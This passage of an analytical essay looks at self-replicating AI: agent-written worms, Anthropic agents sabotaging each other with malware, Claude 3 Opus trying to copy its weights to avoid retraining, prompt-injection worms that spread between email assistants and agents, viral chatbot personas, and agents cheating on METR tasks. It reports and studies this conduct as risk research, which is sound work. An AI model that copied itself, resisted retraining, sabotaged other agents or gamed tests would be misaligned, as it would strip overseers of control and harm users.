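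Calling this job "self-replication" also overstates what happened. The agents made the copies with the normal controls for adding capacity, and the copies stayed on computers that the operator controlled. Excess copies could waste money or overload a system, as the worm at Xerox did, but the operator could have deleted them.

Anthropic's test in August 2026 is more troubling because the agents attacked each other. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three instances of the same model, each told to rewrite one shared program in a different programming language. Only one could succeed, and at first none knew about the others. Over four hours they undid each other's work, came to believe that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and sabotaged them with methods that included self-copying malware. Anthropic based the test on behaviour it had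 seen in real use.

People had asked the agents only to rewrite a program. The agents adopted copying because it helped them finish the job and protect the result, as instrumental convergence predicts. An ordinary goal was enough to lead to this, and nothing suggests that the goal outlasted the task. The agents copied malware they had written, not their own weights, so the experiment is evidence that agents will use replicators as tools but much weaker evidence that they want more copies of themselves.

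The agents also did not do whatever it took to complete their task. Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model, and 98% of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, often with apologies and a request for a human to settle the matter. Older models such as Opus 4.6 mostly ended the conflict by force or never ended it. Mythos-class models often locked the others out before making peace, so they were both better at reaching a truce and quicker to use force. These results fit Thorstad's distinction between a useful step and an irresistible one, since copying was useful to all the agents but how far they went depended on the model.

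Two older experiments come closer to showing models copying themselves for their own reasons. In a 2024 experiment cited by Air and colleagues, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy its weights elsewhere in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. Alexander Meinke and colleagues found that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that they would be replaced.

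In both cases, copying would have protected the model's existing goals from change, much as Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. But the researchers had created the threat and provided an easy way to respond to it. The UK AI Security Institute reported no spontaneous attempts at self-copying in its own evaluations, even though the capability it measured rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The evidence so far supports a tendency to self-copy that depends heavily on the situation, not a constant one.

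### Who supplied the aim

The studies look much less alike once we separate what people asked for from what the system chose to do.

| Study | What people asked for | What the copies were | Who chose copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepliBench | Separate steps of self-copying | No complete copies | The testers |
| Fudan | Mostly, a copy of the system | The AI system | Mostly the researchers |
| Palisade | A break-in and a working model | Qwen's weights and the prompt | The researchers |
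| Toronto | A worm that spreads | The worm | The researchers |
| Anthropic, October | Spread to other devices | A working AI model | The researchers |
| Agent Matrix | A fast, reliable service | The agent's own service | The model, with permission to add capacity |
| Anthropic, August | A program in a new language | Malware written by the agents | The model |

In the experiments where AI systems broke into one machine after another, people had told them to spread. In the experiments where a model chose to copy without being told to, the copies either stayed on the operator's computers or were not copies of the model. No study in the table shows a model deciding, without being asked, to spread its own weights through machines it has broken into. A threat model that starts with a rogue AI has to assume this behavior. The Palisade and Toronto results are directly relevant to a threat model that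 doesn't assume it, in which a criminal or a government releases an AI worm.

But the source of the first instruction may not matter for long. In Palisade's chain, a person wrote the prompt for the agent in Canada, and the copy in Finland received it from another copy. The instruction would have persisted even if the researchers had forgotten about the experiment. If some copies in a longer chain received a damaged prompt that no longer mentioned copying, they would leave no descendants, while copies with the intact prompt would continue to replicate. The instruction would remain common even if no model had an urge to spread, for much the same reason that working copies of a computer worm outnumber broken ones.

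The models' dispositions would still affect the result, because a model that refuses an inherited prompt ends that line of copies, just as a damaged prompt does. Refusals therefore lower R, but selection then favors wordings and models that produce fewer refusals.

None of these studies showed selection of this kind, so Müller and colleagues are still right that self-copying in experiments is not yet a result of evolution. But the October experiment did include inheritance. Nolan reports that when small models left notes for later copies of themselves, the success rate at setting up a model on a device rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. If every copy passes on its notes, this improvement belongs to the second term of the Price equation, not to selection.

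This did not require the weights to change. Copies of one model with the same instructions otherwise behave very similarly. In one of Anthropic's August experiments, 18 of 30 agents working on a game gave their versions of the project the same name. So in a population that shares one set of weights, many of the inherited differences would have to be in the text that the copies pass on.

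## Prompts and chatbot personas that spread through people and agents

Text can spread from one AI system to another even if no model's weights are copied. One model reads a passage and repeats it in its output, which another model then reads. The model copies the text as a photocopier copies a page. It doesn't need a goal of spreading the text, although the person who wrote the text or passes it on may have one.

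### Text that AI assistants pass on

A language model receives its user's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, so a sentence hidden in an email can act as an instruction. Attackers exploit this weakness in what is called prompt injection. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues used it to build Morris II, a worm made of text. *LLM Prompt Injection Worm* (Schneier, 2024) describes a demonstration in which the worm spread between AI email assistants. An assistant stored an incoming message, used it when writing a reply, and so sent the text to the next assistant, along with spam or private data.

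A later version of the study measured how well the text survived repeated copying. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a review, reports that after 20 hops from assistant to assistant, the text still worked nearly 100% of the time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 64% of the time with Gemini 1.5 Pro. If every hop carried the same risk, even the lower figure would mean that each hop produced a working copy about 97.8% of the time, since 0.978^20 ≈ 0.64.

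In one set-up, about one in five of the messages that an infected assistant wrote passed the text to a new assistant. At that rate, R would be above 1 if each infected assistant sent more than about five messages before somebody removed the text. Many people send more than five emails a day, but not every recipient has a vulnerable assistant. If only one in ten did, each infected assistant would have to send more than about 50 messages.

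In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) released self-copying text into simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs. Starting from one agent, the text reached all 10 agents in the smallest town by turn 4.7 on average. Their figures imply that it took about 11 turns in the largest town, little more than twice as long for five times as many agents. Infections grew exponentially at first and then levelled off, as they did with Code Red.

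Those results are for a version of the text that tended to stay in the agents' memories. Another version tended to drop out of memory, and the number of agents carrying it soon fell to zero. R can therefore be above 1 for one wording and below 1 for another in the same kind of town.

In a separate test on small teams of agents, the text spread better through GPT-4o than through the weaker GPT-3.5. GPT-4o ignored the text in 66% of the cases where it failed to spread, compared with only 9% for GPT-3.5, which more often garbled the text or made some other mistake. Much of GPT-3.5's resistance therefore came from errors that better models will not make.

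These experiments nearly meet Lewontin's conditions. The two wordings differed, the agents copied the difference, and it changed how far the text spread. But the researchers had written both wordings and tested them separately. They also counted garbled copies as failures and did not check whether any spread better than the original. With prompts, it is still an assumption that a useful variant would arise by accident and take over, as some macro viruses did.

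Since 2024, researchers have moved from email assistants to agents that can do much more. Agents on one popular system, OpenClaw, manage calendars, shop online, read files and send messages for their owners, according to Fortune (2026), which covered the system under its earlier name, Moltbot. *AgentWorm* (2026) demonstrated self-spreading text among OpenClaw agents in March, and *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) did so across several agent systems in May. Such demonstrations are still rare. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a January survey of attacks that use prompts, had only three cases in its "AI worm" category. The August review describes Morris II as proof that such a worm is feasible, "not an uncontrolled worm observed on public email systems".

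Models still cannot reliably distinguish their users' instructions from planted ones, so developers try to limit the damage instead, according to Ars Technica's *Hackers can use 9 of the most popular AI tools* (2026). This can help a good deal. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), four changes to the design of a six-agent system cut the success rate of injected instructions from 31.2% to 4.2%. If a self-copying text reached ten new agents from each infected one and succeeded at those rates, R would fall from about 3 to 0.4.

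### Personas that people repost

A person wrote the text in each of those experiments to make it spread. It is less clear that anyone deliberately started the spread of chatbot personas, the characters that a chatbot takes on in conversation.

*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Adele Lopez, 2025) describes a wave of chatbot personas that users believed they had "awakened". Lopez read hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts and found almost no cases before January 2025 and a sudden rise in early April. Most began with GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that many ChatGPT users had at the time. The personas wrote at length about spirals, recursion and their own consciousness. Users began to post on their behalf, and some accounts became almost entirely AI-written.

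Two kinds of post could spread a persona. "Seeds" were short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in somebody else's chatbot. "Spores" were longer records of one particular persona, which a user could load into a new chat or another company's model to revive that persona. Some users also published manifestos, hoping future models would learn from them during training.

Lopez called most of these personas parasitic because they got users to spread them while reinforcing the users' false beliefs. Few cases involved psychosis, and many looked harmless. Lopez thought it most likely that the personas' self-perpetuating behaviour had arisen mostly by accident, rather than from deliberate pursuit of a goal.

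The sampling was weak. Lopez had recorded 115 cases, all on Reddit, after checking about half of the communities on one list. From these, Lopez guessed that between about 2,000 and tens of thousands of people were affected. A commenter replied that most people post little or nothing online, so the total could be over a million if affected users post as rarely as everyone else. Lopez also found very few transcripts, so it is hard to tell how much of a persona came from the chatbot rather than the user. The post lists drug use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors, but it has no comparison group, so these traits may partly reflect who posts about such things on Reddit.

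*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) covers the full chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. Chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and such messages were more common in longer conversations. But many of the 19 people came from a support group and others from news stories, so the study cannot show how common the problem is. It also did not measure whether personas spread from one user to another.

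One commenter objected to the word "parasite", arguing that describing Christianity as a text that infects people and makes them build churches would leave out the main reason they build them, which is that they believe it. Similarly, users who posted seeds may have thought they were helping a conscious being in trouble. Another commenter replied that texts that contain claims of sentience will spread well whether or not the claims are true. These points are compatible, because belief explains why a user copies a text, while differences in how much belief texts inspire could explain which ones become common.

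It is harder to establish that the personas inherit anything. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, and about half produced the right sort of persona. A commenter suggested that a seed might work like a prion, a misfolded protein that makes other proteins misfold. The other proteins could already take that shape, so the prion transmits almost no information. If a seed only triggers a disposition the model already had, personas could multiply without any selection among them, as identical copies of a simple computer worm do.

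Researchers could test whether differences between seeds are heritable by running two different seeds in many fresh chats, asking each resulting persona to write a new seed, and repeating the process for several generations. The differences would be heritable if the later seeds resembled their own ancestor more than the other one. *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026) provides material for a related test of whether personas pass between models. It collects 4,536 short stories from 12 models. The models wrote some with no persona and some under the original instructions for Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023.

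Only one of Lewontin's conditions, variation, is well supported for these personas. Inheritance has some support from the seeds and spores that worked. Differential copying is an assumption, since Lopez did not count how many new personas each seed produced.

### Persona parasitology

In *Persona Parasitology* (2026), Raymond Douglas argues that if the comparison with parasites is right, the replicator is the pattern of text, and the persona is more like a symptom. A persona might sincerely ask for peace and friendship while the text that produces it spreads by exploiting people. It might also express distress because distressed personas get reposted more often. We therefore can't judge how dangerous a text is by how kind its persona seems, even if the kindness is real.

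In biology, a parasite that needs its host alive and active tends to do less damage than one that doesn't. Douglas applies this to the routes by which personas might spread:

| Route | What the user has to do | Harm compatible with further spread |
|---|---|---|
| A long private relationship | Keep coming back | Little |
| Recruiting other users online | Stay well enough to post | More, and a dramatic breakdown may attract attention |
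| Text that future models learn from | Upload it once | A great deal |
| Messages between AI systems | Nothing | Selection sets no limit |

Douglas predicted that distinct strains would appear within about a year, each suited to one route, and would come to evade countermeasures within months. If the personas still looked much the same in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection. Checking this properly would take repeated counts of different strains, and Lopez's 115 cases are only a rough starting point.

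The history of GPT-4o is evidence against the idea that the text carried most of the information. OpenAI withdrew the model on 7 August 2025 and restored it within days after users protested. Lopez saw fewer new cases that month, though some still appeared. A commenter on Douglas's post later wrote that the end of GPT-4o seemed to have stopped new cases from forming in large numbers. If the seeds had carried everything a persona needed, the persona should have continued in other models. The commenter thought training had simply taught GPT-4o to produce mystical talk that some users found engaging.

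The successful protest also shows a different kind of selection. A model stayed in use longer because users had become attached to it, and it did not need to plan the campaign or want to survive.

Another commenter objected that training, not natural selection, produces a model's weights. This does not affect Douglas's argument, which is about text. The prion objection is more serious, because it casts doubt on whether the text passes on its differences.

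### Agents defined by a few text files

Personas on Reddit depended on people to repost them. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a March 2026 post by the pseudonymous writer eggsyntax, described agents that could do the copying themselves. An OpenClaw agent differs from others in a set of text files, about 50 kilobytes in size, that hold its personality and instructions. The rest of the software is free to download, and the agent sends requests over the internet to a commercial model for its reasoning.

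Such an agent could reproduce without access to the model's weights. It would copy its files to a rented server, start the software there and pay for the new agent's use of a model. At fifty kilobytes, the files would be less than a two-millionth of the size of the larger Qwen model that Palisade's agents copied. An owner could already ask an agent to do this, which would produce two agents with the same personality. This becomes dangerous if copies keep running and multiplying after people stop supervising them.

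Money is the main obstacle. An agent could start with free services or its owner's credit card, but eventually it would have to earn, beg or steal enough to pay for its server and its model. eggsyntax notes that agents were already trying to support themselves through odd jobs, betting and new cryptocurrencies. Many of these attempts failed, and it was hard to tell real successes from hype.

eggsyntax expects that evolution could follow quickly if a population became established. An agent changes whenever it adds a line to its own files, and most changes to a page of plain English leave it usable, unlike most changes to machine code. An agent could also redesign its successor on purpose. Selection would then act on variants that the agents had designed, much as it did on the Core War programs that a language model rewrote. These agents do pursue goals, but spreading need not be one of them.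 An agent told to earn money might make copies of itself to earn more, and the lineages that copied themselves most would become common.

A commenter expected this selection to favour quantity over quality, as in the organisms biologists call r-selected, which produce many offspring and invest little in each. If an agent spends its money on giving one copy a good start, and that copy has a 50% chance of surviving to reproduce in the same way, R is 0.5 and the line dies out. If the agent splits the money among 100 copies that each have a 2% chance, R is 2. Agents are also bad at holding on to money, and dividing it protects the line against a single theft. The commenter therefore expected the first such agents to be bumbling scammers that would quickly fill every niche that could support them, and put the chance of seeing them by the end of 2026 at 50%. eggsyntax thought slower, more careful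 breeders might come later.

The post calls these agents "not a likely existential threat" and compares the probable harm (scams, spam and wasted computing power) to that of computer viruses. In the comments, eggsyntax put the chance of serious harm in 2026, excluding scams started by people, below 20%. The same commenter pointed out that the ability to mutate does not guarantee success, since many evolutionary lines go extinct.

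Other commenters were more sceptical. One found that an OpenClaw agent kept asking permission before doing anything, and argued that the best models cost too much for an agent funding itself through petty fraud. Another doubted that agents could get past the checks websites use to block bots. The first commenter expected the risk to become much more serious within six to nine months, once open-weight models caught up with the best models available in March. Anthropic's October test supports part of that forecast, although the open-weight model in it did not have to cover its own costs.

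These agents meet the conditions of variation and inheritance almost automatically, because they can edit their files and a copied file keeps the edits. The untested condition is differential copying, which would require a population of agents to reproduce without human supervision for long enough that some versions outnumber others. eggsyntax was forecasting such a population, not reporting one. While the agents depend on a few companies for capable models, those companies can cut off their access. eggsyntax expects this control to weaken as open-weight models improve and agents become able to run their own.

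## Whether something without goals can defeat people trying to stop it

If AI agents began to copy themselves without supervision, people would try to stop them. Researchers who think a catastrophe requires a goal-directed agent expect people to defeat anything without goals, because only people would be able to plan. Researchers who think selection could be enough can point to diseases, which kill millions of people a year without being able to plan.

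### Antibiotic resistance

Bacterial infections killed roughly 8.9 million people in 2019. People designed antibiotics to stop these infections, but selection has made the drugs less effective. When a patient takes an antibiotic, any bacteria it cannot kill keep multiplying, and their descendants inherit the resistance.

Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues (2024), in *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021*, estimated the death toll of resistance in two ways. About 1.14 million fewer people would have died in 2021 if drugs had worked against every resistant infection, and 4.71 million fewer if none of those infections had happened. The smaller number is the better measure of how far selection has beaten the drugs, because the larger one includes people who would have died even if the drugs had worked. Naghavi and colleagues forecast that the smaller number will reach 1.91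 million in 2050.

These estimates come from models and may be too low. Gavi's *Drug resistance could be behind twice as many Asian hospital deaths* summarises a study of 10,000 patients in 19 countries. In that study, resistance accounted for a much larger share of deaths from severe hospital infections than in modelled estimates.

Defenders saw drug resistance coming, but many have not acted on their plans. According to The Straits Times' *Drug-resistant infections putting modern medicine at risk, WHO warns* (2026), nearly nine in ten countries have a national plan against it, but only 42 fund, use and check theirs. People also select for resistance by overusing antibiotics in medicine and farming. Each patient or farmer benefits from the drug, but resistance harms everybody. Hendrycks argues that competition limits foresight in a similar way.

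Acting on the plans may not be enough either. Singer and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance associated with modifiable human antibiotic consumption* that 10% less antibiotic use would be associated with about 38,000 fewer deaths from resistance a year, only about 3% of the 1.14 million total. They inferred this from differences between countries, so actually cutting use might have a different effect.

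But people have other defences, such as vaccines and clean water, which prevent infections whether or not the bacteria resist drugs. Between 1990 and 2021, deaths from resistance fell by more than half among children under five, although they rose by more than 80% among people aged 70 and over. Naghavi and colleagues estimate that better care and better access to antibiotics could prevent 92 million deaths between 2025 and 2050. New drugs against Gram-negative bacteria, a large group that includes *E. coli*, would prevent about 11 million deaths from resistance.

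Resistance is therefore good evidence that something without goals can keep getting past a planned defence for decades, but much weaker evidence that it could defeat humanity. The 1.14 million deaths were about 0.014% of the world's population, far below Grey and Segerie's threshold for a catastrophe, which is about 10%.

### How long selection takes

Selection also needs time. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, worked out how long a population takes to adjust to a sudden change in its surroundings. A new defence would be such a change.

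In their model, each individual takes one of two actions, A or B. In each generation only one of the actions succeeds, and individuals that chose the other leave no offspring. A lineage that always chose A would die out the first time A failed. It grows fastest in the long run if the share of its members choosing A equals the chance that A will succeed. If that chance is p and the share is f, the growth the lineage loses per generation is

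p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

Lo and Zhao suppose that p suddenly rises from 0.4 to 0.6. Most of the population still has f = 0.4 and loses about 0.081 per generation, so a lineage that already has f = 0.6 typically grows about 8% faster than the rest. If this lineage starts as one individual in 10,000, it reaches half the population after about

ln(9,999) / 0.0811 ≈ 114 generations.

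Making the new behaviour ten times rarer at the start adds another 28 generations. Lo and Zhao call this delay the "seed penalty". If no individual has the behaviour at the start, selection can never produce it, because the model leaves out mutation.

They compared selection alone with two faster processes. In one, individuals learn part of the better behaviour and pass on what they learned. In the other, individuals also try variants of their behaviour and keep the best before learning. The table shows how long each population took to recover 99% of the growth it had lost.

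| How the population adapts | Generations needed |
|---|---|
| Selection alone | 145 |
| Selection, and learning that closes 10% of the remaining gap each generation | 22 |
| The same, after trying one variant that closes up to half of the gap | 6.2 |
| The same, after trying ten variants and keeping the best | 3.9 |

The exact numbers depend on the assumptions. For example, if learning closed less than about 8% of the gap each generation, selection alone would be faster in the long run.

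Whether 145 generations gives defenders enough time depends on how long a generation lasts. In Palisade's experiment, copying took up to an hour. At an hour per generation, 145 generations would take six days, and 6.2 generations would take about six hours. If each generation took three days, which is closer to what Zhou and Freeman expect on cheap devices, the population that tried one variant at a time would need less than three weeks, while selection alone would need 14 months, long enough for a security team to do a great deal.

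Population size matters too, because it affects whether a variant that can get past the defence exists at all. If each copy has an independent chance u of being such a variant, the chance of finding at least one among N copies is

1 − (1 − u)^N.

If u is one in a million, a billion bacteria will almost certainly include hundreds of resistant ones. Slammer infected 75,000 machines, and among that many copies of a program, the chance of even one resistant copy is about 7%. Ordinary software copies are usually identical, which makes u smaller still. So the success of bacteria against antibiotics does not carry over directly to software, which has far smaller populations and less useful variation.

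Trying out variants has its own weakness, because the method used to judge them can be wrong. If the method in Lo and Zhao's model is wrongly set to favor f = 0.55 instead of 0.6, the individuals settle near 0.55 within a few generations, and trying more variants only gets them there faster. Selection eventually corrects the mistake, because a lineage at 0.6 still grows about 0.5% faster. But starting from one in 10,000, that lineage would need roughly 1,800 generations to reach half the population.

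Defenders can mislead a planning agent about what will help it survive, but they can't do this to selection, because it has no beliefs and depends only on which copies survive.

### When spreading means doing less harm

A variant that gets past a defence is not necessarily more harmful than the one it replaces. Selection favours variants that spread, and causing a lot of damage can make it harder to spread.

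The best-known example is the myxoma virus, which scientists released in Australia in 1950 to control European rabbits. *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* (Kerr, Cattadori and colleagues, 2022) reports that the original strain killed 99.8% of infected rabbits. It killed tens of millions, perhaps hundreds of millions, within a few months. But slightly weaker strains took over within two years, according to *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents*, even though people continued to release highly lethal ones. People could not keep the lethal strain common, despite working against a virus that had no goals.

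Mosquitoes and fleas carry the virus from the skin of one rabbit to another. The original strain killed a rabbit in 10 to 12 days, which left little time for insects to pick it up. Weaker strains let rabbits live longer and so had more chances to spread, but the immune system could control the weakest ones. The approximation used for computer worms, R ≈ K × L, shows how the middle can win. These numbers are hypothetical:

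| Strain | New infections per day (K) | Days infectious (L) | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very lethal | 0.6 | 5 | 3 |
| Moderately lethal | 0.5 | 16 | 8 |
| Mild | 0.1 | 20 | 2 |

Biologists call this the virulence trade-off, where virulence means the harm a disease does to its host. *Virulence evolution in response to vaccination* describes how Roy Anderson and Robert May used the rabbit data to show that the virus would spread best at intermediate virulence.

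Even "intermediate" virulence meant that most infected rabbits died. Between 1951 and 1980, most strains killed 60% to 95% of the laboratory rabbits that researchers infected with them. *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* (Kerr, Liu and colleagues, 2015) cites May and Anderson's argument against the idea that diseases naturally become harmless. They argue that a disease can end up harmless only if its virulence affects neither how easily it spreads nor how long its host stays infectious.

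Later the virus became deadlier again. Wild rabbits had evolved resistance, and some strains from the 1990s killed laboratory rabbits faster than the original had. Kerr, Cattadori and colleagues tested five strains from 2012 on rabbits without resistance, and three of the strains killed every rabbit. They suggest that selection had favoured viruses that suppress inflammation in the skin, because such viruses can multiply there for longer and reach more insects. In some strains, this suppression also weakens the immune system so badly that bacteria overrun the rabbit's body, so the extra deaths would be a side effect of what helps the virus spread.

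For a self-copying program, the host is the computer it runs on. The trade-off helps to explain why Conficker, which left computers working, lasted for years. But the trade-off gives much less protection to people harmed in other ways. If copies of an AI agent paid for their servers by defrauding strangers, the strangers would not be hosts, and their losses would reduce R only if the fraud led somebody to find and remove the copies. Selection could therefore favour programs that do little damage to the computers they run on but seriously harm other people.

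### How goal-directed current models are

An agent with a lasting goal could prepare for a defence before people mount it, so the threat depends partly on how goal-directed AI systems are. Researchers have begun to measure this.

The difficulty is that a system may fail at a task because it lacks the ability, not because it is poorly directed at the goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated the two by first testing models on each part of a task. They then calculated

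goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (achievable score − random score),

where the achievable score is what the model would get if it used all the abilities it had shown on the parts. If random choices score 10, a model could achieve 20 and it actually scores 16, its goal-directedness is 0.6.

In one task, models had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each height measurement was slightly wrong, so measuring each block several times was worthwhile. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then went ahead without doing so. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash coming closest. Telling one of the models to "really go for it" helped only a little.

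Everitt and colleagues found that models ranked similarly in goal-directedness across tasks, which suggests that it is a fairly stable trait. But they measured only how well models pursued goals given in their instructions, not whether models have goals of their own. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), harder tasks and irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected an agent's behaviour, but the agent handled instrumental goals well. These are the intermediate steps that matter in arguments about power-seeking.

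Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models that fail do so consistently, as if pursuing a wrong goal, or unpredictably. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance is how much the results differ from each other. Suppose the right answer is 0. A model that always answers 3 has a squared bias of 9 and no variance. A model that answers 3 half the time and −3 the other half has no bias and a variance of 9. Both have an average squared error of 9, but only the first is always wrong in the same direction. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

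In tests of Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, programming and safety, variance accounted for more of the models' error the longer they reasoned or acted. This was true even between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, so it was not only because hard questions take longer.

Model size had a mixed effect. Larger Qwen models became more consistent in their errors on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned the right target faster than they learned to pursue it consistently.

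These results offer little support for coherence arguments, which suggest that more capable systems will become more consistent. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

That conclusion goes further than the measurements support, because error-incoherence is only the proportion of error that is not bias. If a model's error falls from 100, of which 50 is bias, to 10, of which 2 is bias, its error-incoherence rises from 50% to 80%, although it makes much smaller errors of both kinds. The models also date from 2025, and the main tasks had clear right answers. Hägele and colleagues themselves worry that if developers train a model towards a badly specified goal, bias will come to dominate as the model improves.

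AI agents show signs of such consistent errors. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* discusses tests in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks, often in ways it thought people would not have considered. 80,000 Hours attributes this to companies' training methods, which reward models for convincing people that they have solved a problem. The same habit could lead an agent to take extra computing power if that helped it finish a task, without any plan for what came afterwards.

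### Good reasoning without a lasting goal

These findings suggest a case between the rogue agent and the mindless worm. A system might reason well within each task and have no goal that outlasts it, while copying sustains the population. Each copy would receive an instruction to spread, carry it out as an ordinary task, pass it on and stop. The worm built by a Toronto-led team, which worked out a different attack for each machine, came close to this in a laboratory.

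Such a population would not have selection's main weakness, which is having to wait for a lucky mutation. When people closed one route, each copy could look for another within the same run. The population's speed would be closer to Lo and Zhao's 6 generations than to their 145. Their faster process does not require a lasting goal either. It needs only individuals that try out variants, a way to tell which variant is best, and offspring that inherit the result.

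Unsteady behaviour would not necessarily protect the defenders. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging over many attempts reduces variance, but noted that this is rarely practical in the real world, where an agent often cannot undo its actions. A population of copies has a crude substitute for averaging, because failed copies leave no descendants and the next generation starts from the copies that worked. If four out of five attempts to copy fail in unpredictable ways, R is still above 1 when each copy makes more than five attempts.

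The defenders could still plan further ahead. They could spend a month preparing to close many routes at once, and copies that planned only a few hours ahead would have no reason to prepare for that. A lineage might still become more cautious if copies that drew less attention lasted longer, as Chess imagined for a silent macro virus, but only in response to dangers that had already removed less cautious copies. The defenders' advantage would shrink if the tasks became longer, since an agent that works on one task for months can plan months ahead.

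Removing the inherited instruction from some of the copies would help distinguish such a population from a rogue agent. A rogue agent that wanted to survive would keep spreading, while these copies would finish whatever task they had left and stop. Blocking the route by which the copies spread would not distinguish the two, since both would look for another.

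## Safety measures aimed at a model's goals

If copies spread because each carries out an inherited instruction, the model's own values may be fine. Researchers designed many safety measures for a different problem, an agent with bad goals. That problem still matters, and Bengio's September 2026 post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes agents that escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks and coordinated towards goals nobody had specified. Measures designed for it vary considerably in how much they help when no goal is at fault.

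### Training good values

Hendrycks's first remedy is to give AI systems better objectives, the rules that reward or penalise behaviour during training. Loopholes make this difficult. In 1908, people in Paris gave a dog a steak for rescuing a child from the Seine, and the dog began pushing children in. An AI system trained to score points in a boat-racing game circled the same three targets and never finished the race. To stop a system from taking one value to an extreme, Hendrycks suggests a simulated "moral parliament", in which delegates for different moral theories bargain and vote. Theories that people think are more likely to be correct get more delegates.

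Value training is meant to prevent harm that comes from what a system values. It can still help when the system has no bad goal, because a model that cares about people may refuse a harmful instruction from anyone. But each copy sees only its own small job, and the harm may come from the combined effect of many copies. Hendrycks cites Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which neighbourhoods can become highly segregated even though every resident wants some diversity.

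Selection also limits how long good training lasts. Imagine that badly trained systems get copied 5% more than well-trained ones each round, like the coding-assistant variant, which took 94 rounds to grow from 1% of the population to half. If training is a hundred times more thorough and leaves only one bad system in 10,000, the bad systems reach half after

ln 9,999 / ln 1.05 ≈ 189 rounds.

A hundredfold improvement in training only doubles the delay before badly trained systems become widespread. If customers prefer well-trained systems, as Cowen expected, the share of badly trained ones instead shrinks, however large it was at the start. Good values are therefore stable if they help a system get copied, or if developers keep correcting the systems that lack them.

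### Training models to refuse to copy themselves

Refusal training is narrower, but it can stop a copy that has no bad goal of its own and is following a criminal's instructions. If we count the larger Qwen model's refusals as failures, its success rate at the last step of Palisade's experiment falls from about 6% to 1.3%. Each copy would then have needed to attack about 75 servers, instead of about 16, for R to exceed 1.

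However, the model has to recognise what it is being asked to do. Claude Opus 4.6 installed Qwen on other machines, so a rule against self-copying would not strictly have applied. The agents in the Agent Matrix study made too many copies of their own service while doing a legitimate job. A rule broad enough to cover both cases could also stop a model from doing ordinary work, such as adding capacity to a busy website. If some wordings of an inherited prompt produce fewer refusals, those wordings will spread.

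### Tests for deception and readings of a model's internals

A system with a hidden aim may behave well only while people are testing it. Hendrycks compares this to Volkswagen's cars, whose software reduced emissions only during official tests. The US government meant to reward clean cars but instead rewarded cars that passed the tests. Hendrycks concludes that even difficult behavioural tests cannot eliminate deception in highly intelligent agents, which can behave as expected until the test is over.

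Such tests can still catch harmful behaviour that no goal caused, if it appears during testing. Honesty also helps, because an honest copy would tell an investigator that it had been instructed to spread. But it couldn't report what it didn't know, for example that its inherited notes had become common because they helped earlier copies avoid detection. Tests can also be unreliable when nothing is trying to deceive the testers, as with the digital organisms that copied slowly only under test conditions.

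Hendrycks proposes combining many imperfect measures, like slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places. If three checks each miss 10% of dangerous systems and their failures are independent, only 0.1% get past all three, but up to 10% do if the checks tend to miss the same systems. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines whether safety methods fail independently or together. Copying makes this question more pressing because the descendants of a system that got past all three checks may inherit the traits that let it through, and the same checks could then miss nearly all of them.

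Researchers might avoid the limits of behavioural tests by trying to reverse-engineer the model's neural network, or by training other networks to search it for deception and dangerous plans. Both methods assume that the aim is somewhere in the model. In a population that shares one set of weights, the harmful and harmless copies differ only in the text they carry. Inspecting the weights cannot tell them apart, though reading the text might, and text is usually much easier to understand.

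Selection among models may favour those that are hard to inspect. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes AI systems as selfish, in the broad sense, if they help people build more intelligent but less interpretable systems, since this reduces human control. If opaque designs work better, companies will copy them, even if neither the systems nor their makers want secrecy.

### Drexler's AI services

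Other proposals are meant to avoid building agents with broad, lasting goals. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that people could get the benefits of superintelligent AI from a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task, such as translating a book, with limited time and resources. Developing a new service is also a bounded task, so the collection could grow to cover everything a general agent might do.

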